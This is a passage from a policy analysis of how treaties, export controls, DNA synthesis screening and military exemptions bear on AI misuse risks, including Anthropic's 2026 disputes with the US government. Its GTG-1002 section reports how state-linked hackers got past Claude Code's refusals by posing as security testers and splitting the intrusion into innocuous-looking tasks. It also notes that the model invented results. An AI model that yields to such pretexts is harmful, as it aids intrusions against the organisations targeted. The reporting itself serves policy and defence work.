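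No Chinese developer has publicly delayed or altered a release because of biological or chemical risks. The Shanghai evaluators left open whether most models were in the yellow zone for those risks in 2025.

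## Treaties, export controls and synthesis screening that already apply

The United States, China and the EU's member states outlawed biological and chemical weapons under treaties they accepted decades before they wrote any guidance on AI. The main treaties bind all of them in the same words. But treaties bind states, so they affect a developer that publishes a dangerous model only through national law.

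### The weapons treaties and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bases its prohibition on purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. For example, chlorine that a waterworks holds legally becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in an artillery shell.

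The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may examine. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in England in 2018 was not listed at the time, but using it as a weapon still broke the convention. If someone used AI to design a new poison and made it as a weapon, the convention would cover it without amendment.

A test of purpose works well in court, where prosecutors can show what a suspect bought, wrote and built. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot's users, because the developer may see only a question about chemistry.

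The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States, China and France, from helping any other state make nuclear weapons. The other EU states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The ban on assistance concerns help to states, so it does not directly cover help to a terrorist group.

The UN Security Council addressed that gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. States may not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also outlaw such attempts, including helping or financing them, and control exports of related materials and technology. Missiles count as a means of delivery, so the resolution covers all four kinds of weapon that TC260 names. It does not mention radiological weapons.

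All four instruments apply to the United States, China and every EU state.

| Instrument | Rule on assistance covers help to | Main check on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | States and international organisations | No inspectorate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Anyone | International inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | States without nuclear weapons | International inspections, mainly in those states |
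| Resolution 1540 | Non-state actors | States' reports to a UN committee |

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to covering AI developers. It bars states from helping anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons, and requires them to impose the same ban on people and companies. US criminal law therefore punishes anyone who knowingly helps another person make a chemical weapon.

The word "knowingly" protects most developers. A company that offers a general model to millions of people may be aware that one of them might misuse it, but it does not normally know that it is helping to make a weapon. Prosecutors would have a much better case if its staff had confirmed that a customer was making nerve agent and left the account open. Criminal law therefore gives a developer a strong reason to stop an attacker it has found, but little reason to look for one, test the model or filter its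 training data.

### Export controls on knowledge

Export controls come closer to covering AI models because they restrict knowledge as well as goods. The US Export Administration Regulations control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use certain items. An unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen can qualify, and emailing it abroad is an export. Giving it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country.

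EU Regulation 2021/821 covers technology sent electronically, or made available, to people outside the EU. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technical data and applies to transfers from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones. Both laws also let governments require a licence for unlisted items that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

US and EU export controls exempt published information, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook is probably not exporting controlled technology under those rules. China's export control law has no general exemption for published information, but the commerce ministry has included one in particular controls, such as its 2025 rules on rare-earth technology.

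An answer that goes beyond textbook material is harder to classify. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual outputs might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* On this theory, a developer whose model worked out a new production method for a foreign user would have exported that method. The developer could hardly have applied for a licence, because it would not have known the answer, or perhaps the user's nationality, in advance.

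The status of model weights under export controls is also unsettled. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and rescinded it on 19 November 2026, removing the entry for weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The EU's 2025 control list had no entry for weights either. Chinese companies regularly publish their models' weights, so their government evidently does not treat its export law as a general barrier to publication.

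The exemption for published information creates an odd incentive, because a company that might need a licence to send unpublished weights to one foreign partner could avoid any licence requirement by making them public.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

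Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Anthropic partly lifted Fable's safeguards for the select users of Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The reported worry was that users could find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits.

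Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Outsiders could not easily judge this argument from marginal risk, because by Anthropic's account the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

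The legal basis was also doubtful. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had reasoned that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power.

The department might reply that even remote access lets a rival copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

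The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A customer had sued by then, but because the order has ended, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

For 18 days, the US government used a binding power that is not in NIST's guidance, and used it over hacking rather than biological or chemical weapons. The order regulated who could use the models but set no standard that other developers could design their safeguards to meet.

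### Limits on testing and sharing

Export rules can also obstruct the testing that AI guidance asks for. An evaluator who gets an unpublished production method from a model may need a licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague. NIST acknowledges in the misuse draft that export and dual-use research rules can limit such work, and warns that information about these weapons may be closely guarded.

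The June order is a severe case of this problem. Read literally, it barred British government testers as well as foreign criminals. If Anthropic had needed an independent European evaluator to meet the Code, it would first have had to apply for a licence.

Dual-use research rules apply in the laboratory. American institutions with federal funding must review certain experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. China's Biosecurity Law allows only organisations legally established in China to carry out higher-risk biotechnology research there, and they must obtain approval or register the work. Researchers can avoid most of these limits by using harmless proxies, but their results are then weaker evidence about the real task.

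An exemption for approved evaluators would help. It would probably work best between allies, since the US and China are unlikely to let each other's experts see what their models can do with a pathogen.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets a pathogen's design from a model still has to turn it into physical material. Companies that offer nucleic acid synthesis (making DNA and RNA to order) can refuse to supply that material. This check works even if the attacker used an open-weight model without safeguards.

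A gene synthesis company that screens its orders first compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. Jason Gammack, whose own company screens its orders, calls this "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). A supplier that skips the checks saves money and may win orders that others refuse.

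AI also makes the comparison less reliable, because a design tool might alter a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known toxin but still works like one. A screener would then have to predict what the sequence does.

In the United States, the Biden administration's 2024 framework required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The replacement missed that deadline, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the administration as having largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity in the meantime.

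From 13 October 2026, a stricter technical standard was due to require suppliers to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble something on a government list. The promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared by 2 October, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new American policy applies to federally funded science and that Congress would have to legislate to cover everyone else. A private buyer can therefore still use a supplier that does not screen.

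The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in Congress in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers. It would also set up a NIST testing site for biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening. The rule they want would put most of the cost on DNA companies instead of their own, though they may well be right about the danger.

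The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would introduce mandatory checks for sellers of certain synthetic DNA and of benchtop machines that make it. It seems not to have become law by late 2026. China's Biosecurity Law requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register, and bars individuals from buying them. It does not expressly require DNA companies to screen every order, and China seems to have no other national rule that does. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are Chinese, by ChinaTalk's count.

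The United States, the EU and China control exports of genetic material from listed pathogens, so a supplier that ships abroad needs to know what it is sending. These controls do not cover domestic orders.

Partial screening coverage protects less than it seems to. If 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, a buyer who picks a supplier at random gets caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If suppliers do not warn each other, a buyer who tries three at random has about a 63% chance that at least one will fill the order (1 − 0.72³). A buyer who knows which suppliers do not screen will almost certainly succeed by ordering from one of them. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio therefore wants more than 80% coverage by 2030 and policies that keep would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026),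 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if the United States made screening a condition of selling there, many foreign companies would adopt it without a treaty. The condition would not affect suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

### No comparable treaty for cyber weapons

No treaty bans states from developing or keeping cyber weapons. Banning the code itself would make little sense, because defenders use much of it too, and inspectors could not count copies of a program as they count shells. The UN's members have instead endorsed voluntary norms, drawn up in 2015, against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime and against knowingly letting attackers operate from their territory.

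The United States, the EU and China have not all joined the same cybercrime treaty. The United States and nearly all EU states belong to the Budapest Convention of 2001, but China does not. China and the EU signed a newer UN convention in October 2025, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. Both conventions require countries to outlaw hacking and the supply of tools made mainly for it. These rules would probably not cover a general-purpose AI model unless its developer deliberately sold it for crime.

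The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that includes the United States and most EU states but not China, covers some software for delivering and controlling hacking tools. Its members made exceptions for sharing information about vulnerabilities because broad controls would also have stopped defenders from warning each other.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one has "AI".

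On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

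Misuse may not be the main concern of the planned US-China AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says a likely reason for an alert is an AI agent breaking into websites by itself. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also includes deliberate attacks that use AI. Triolo adds that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. China's reporting rules do not clearly cover developers in such cases, and the United States has only state laws and voluntary advice.

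Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither leader mentioned biological or chemical weapons in these statements.

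On the same day, new American rules began restricting advanced chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The United States was therefore offering to share safety methods while trying to slow Chinese AI development. The two aims can coexist, but Chinese officials may hesitate to reveal a model's dangerous abilities to the American government if it could use the information to justify further restrictions.

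ChinaTalk argues that the talks should cover DNA screening, which would cost AI companies little and is easier to check than what an AI laboratory does with its models. Neither government has announced that screening is on the agenda.

### Treaties as a common basis

The treaties are a firmer common basis than the AI texts for deciding which weapons nobody may build. An American official who asks China to stop a terrorist group from getting a biological weapon can cite a duty that China has already accepted. China has accepted no such duty under NIST's draft or the EU Code, nor has the United States under Framework 2.0.

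The common basis is much weaker for deciding what a developer must do. The treaties don't help a company judge whether an uplift of 15 percentage points is too much, or whether to publish its weights. The Biological Weapons Convention also shows that a shared prohibition can last for decades without anyone to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped found the convention, then violated it by running a huge secret weapons programme.

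Resolution 1540 may be most useful for physical safeguards. It already obliges all three governments to control materials that could help non-state actors build a biological weapon. A government could cite that duty to justify making its DNA suppliers screen domestic orders, without first agreeing with the others on how dangerous any AI model is.

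## Military and state use left outside the rules

Resolution 1540 and much of the AI guidance concern non-state actors, but governments also use AI models for hacking, spying and war. A developer has as much reason to stop a foreign government's hackers from misusing its model as it has to stop any other attacker. But if that government buys a model for its own armed forces, most of the rules don't apply to how it uses the model.

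### States as possible misusers

In the misuse draft, NIST includes states among the hackers that developers should consider. It notes that a nation state and a criminal organisation might use automated vulnerability discovery differently and so would need separate threat profiles. However, all three of its sample profiles for chemical and biological weapons describe non-state actors. NIST's focus on marginal risk may explain the difference, since a government with its own scientists and laboratories would gain little from a chatbot's advice.

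That reasoning fits a large, established weapons programme better than a small new one. A government with money and a secure laboratory but few specialists has already overcome most of the operational barriers. A model that supplied know-how could help that government more than it would help a lone novice without a laboratory. Developers are free to write a profile for such a government, but they would need help from intelligence agencies to do it well.

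The Code's definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence mention "malicious actors" without defining the term, so it can include states. A signatory that reads it that way and writes a scenario about a state hacking unit has to give its testers more time and better tools than one that considers only criminals. To prevent model theft, the Code requires security that can at least stop non-state attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million.

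In Framework 2.0, TC260 names extremists and terrorists as the people who might use AI to obtain weapons. Sheehan and Singer also quote its warning that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Neither passage mentions states. Version 1.0 warned that AI could help someone interfere in other countries' internal affairs, but that warning was about disinformation, not weapons.

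Non-state actors are an easier subject for diplomacy between China and the United States, because neither government has to accuse the other. The 2026 Tsinghua collection by Lu and colleagues is about such actors, and one chapter is about whether the two countries can work together to curb the risk.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. The company had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. China rejected the accusation.

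The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a few. To avoid refusals, they claimed to work for a security company testing its clients' defences, and divided the attack into small jobs that looked harmless.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each intrusion. By NIST's formula for automation, the same hackers could carry out five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, and the hackers had to check them. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to verify its account.

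If Anthropic identified the group correctly, a state that already has skilled hackers found a commercial American model useful. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that states gain little from AI, at least in hacking. Anthropic could detect the campaign because it ran the model itself. A state that wants to avoid detection can run an open-weight model on its own servers, and those models have become much better at hacking since 2025.

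### What the exemptions cover

The AI Act leaves national security to the EU's member states. Under Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act also doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies to any kind of entity, including private contractors. It also covers systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

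Many systems have more than one use. Recital 24 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, explains how to treat them.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armed forces | No |
| A company sells a system for civilian and military purposes | Yes, to the company; the military use remains exempt |
| An army adopts a civilian system | Not to the army's use |
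| A police force or aid agency takes over a military system | Yes; the new user must make sure it complies |

The exemption covers AI systems, whereas the duties on CBRN and cyber risks fall on providers of general-purpose models. A company that offers one model to both the public and an army must therefore still assess and reduce that model's risks. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model built only for a defence ministry. Its provider could argue that it never put the model on the market, or that regulating the model would interfere with a member state's responsibility for national security.

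In the United States, Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department for guidelines but excluded "AI used as a component of a national security system". Federal law defines national security systems to cover intelligence, military command and weapons, but not routine administration such as payroll. The exclusion limited what NIST had to write about, but it makes little difference to developers because NIST's draft is voluntary.

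NIST's list of who should help manage misuse includes government agencies as sharers of threat information and enforcers of the law, but doesn't discuss them as customers. NIST's draft counts damage to US national security among the harms to assess, so an American cyber operation against a foreign network would be unlikely to count as misuse. California's SB 53 is binding, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

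China's Interim Measures cover only generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to systems the army builds for itself. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

### One model for civilian and military customers

A signatory to the Code must tell the AI Office how people use its model and describe every version on the market or in use, including any differences in safeguards. This includes any military version that refuses fewer requests. However, the Code allows redactions that national security laws require, and officials in Brussels would find it hard to check whether American secrecy rules required a particular redaction.

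For security, the signatory must also keep track of every device that stores unreleased weights, but it may have no access to a copy on a classified military network.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Military customers may also object to a developer's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts.

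Anthropic refused such a term on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because existing laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the Pentagon was right about the law, Anthropic's limits would rarely have affected the Pentagon's work. The Pentagon still had a reason to reject them, because a contract could give Anthropic a say in whether a particular operation violated the limits, possibly during a war.

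Hegseth made the designations under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August, a federal court in California found one designation invalid and an unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law used for the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law used for the second covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic had hostile intentions. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged this decision too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

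The court's reasons could affect other developers' safeguards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later fixed the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

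NIST suggests refusal training as a safeguard, so a developer that follows this advice might give the Pentagon a reason to exclude its model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the law could now affect other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Yet the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, reportedly out of concern that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The two positions are compatible if officials want strong safeguards on other people's use of AI but not on their own.

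The dispute was not about chemical or biological weapons, and "any lawful use" would not allow anyone to develop them, because treaties and US criminal law forbid it. The phrase is much less restrictive for hacking, because US law can allow American cyber operations against other countries.

### Rules for the exempt uses

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain weapons before development. But the directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to an AI agent that breaks into networks.

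A framework issued with the October 2024 presidential memorandum forbids agencies from removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump did not revoke the memorandum when he revoked Executive Order 14110, but it is unclear how closely agencies still follow it.

EU member states set their own military policies. In 2021, the French armed forces ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones under human command. All EU member states and China are parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

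China's statements on military AI call for human control, but its proposed limits are narrow. In 2022, it suggested banning only autonomous weapons that have all of five features. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so the ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

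These policies mostly concern whether a person approves an attack. They offer little guidance on how much a model may help a state's own hackers.

### Arguments about the exemptions

The simplest argument for the European exemption is that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. However, the exemption is hard to reconcile with EU case law, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal website. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a government orders telecoms companies to give data to its intelligence agencies. By the same reasoning, the EU could perhaps regulate a company that supplies AI to an intelligence agency, even if it couldn't regulate the agency itself. Verfassungsblog also warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is not exempt. A police unit that investigates terrorism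 could plausibly claim to be working on either.

US Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made a similar argument in April, saying that military control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). That is a good reason not to let a supplier direct operations, but a weaker reason to punish one for its terms, since the government could buy a different model, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

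Another argument is that war already has its own law. During negotiations on the AI Act, the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council called international law the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force, in a draft quoted by ECNL (2022). This is convincing for a targeting system, but the law of war mainly governs armed conflict, and states do much of their hacking in peacetime. International law has no general ban on espionage, so a campaign like GTG-1002 could be exempt from AI rules and also fall outside the law of war.

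Militaries have reason to limit who sees their test results, because publishing what their models can do would help enemies prepare. This does not justify skipping the tests, and the US government's voluntary testing agreements with developers already allow for tests in classified settings.

Critics can object that the exemptions leave out the actors with the best hackers and the most money. Defenders can point out that guidance for companies couldn't control a foreign intelligence service anyway, but a developer can still look for the service's accounts and close them, as Anthropic did. They can also point out that legislatures and courts already oversee a government's own agencies, but how well they do so varies, and China has no independent court or legislature that could restrain its army.

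Even a well-supervised army could put civilians at risk by using a version of an AI model with fewer safeguards, because that version would be valuable to a thief or dishonest employee, who could use or sell it. A narrower exemption could let armed forces use capabilities that the public can't, while still requiring the developer to test and protect the military version and report any theft to officials with security clearance. In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models may already require much of this when the same model is also on the civilian market.
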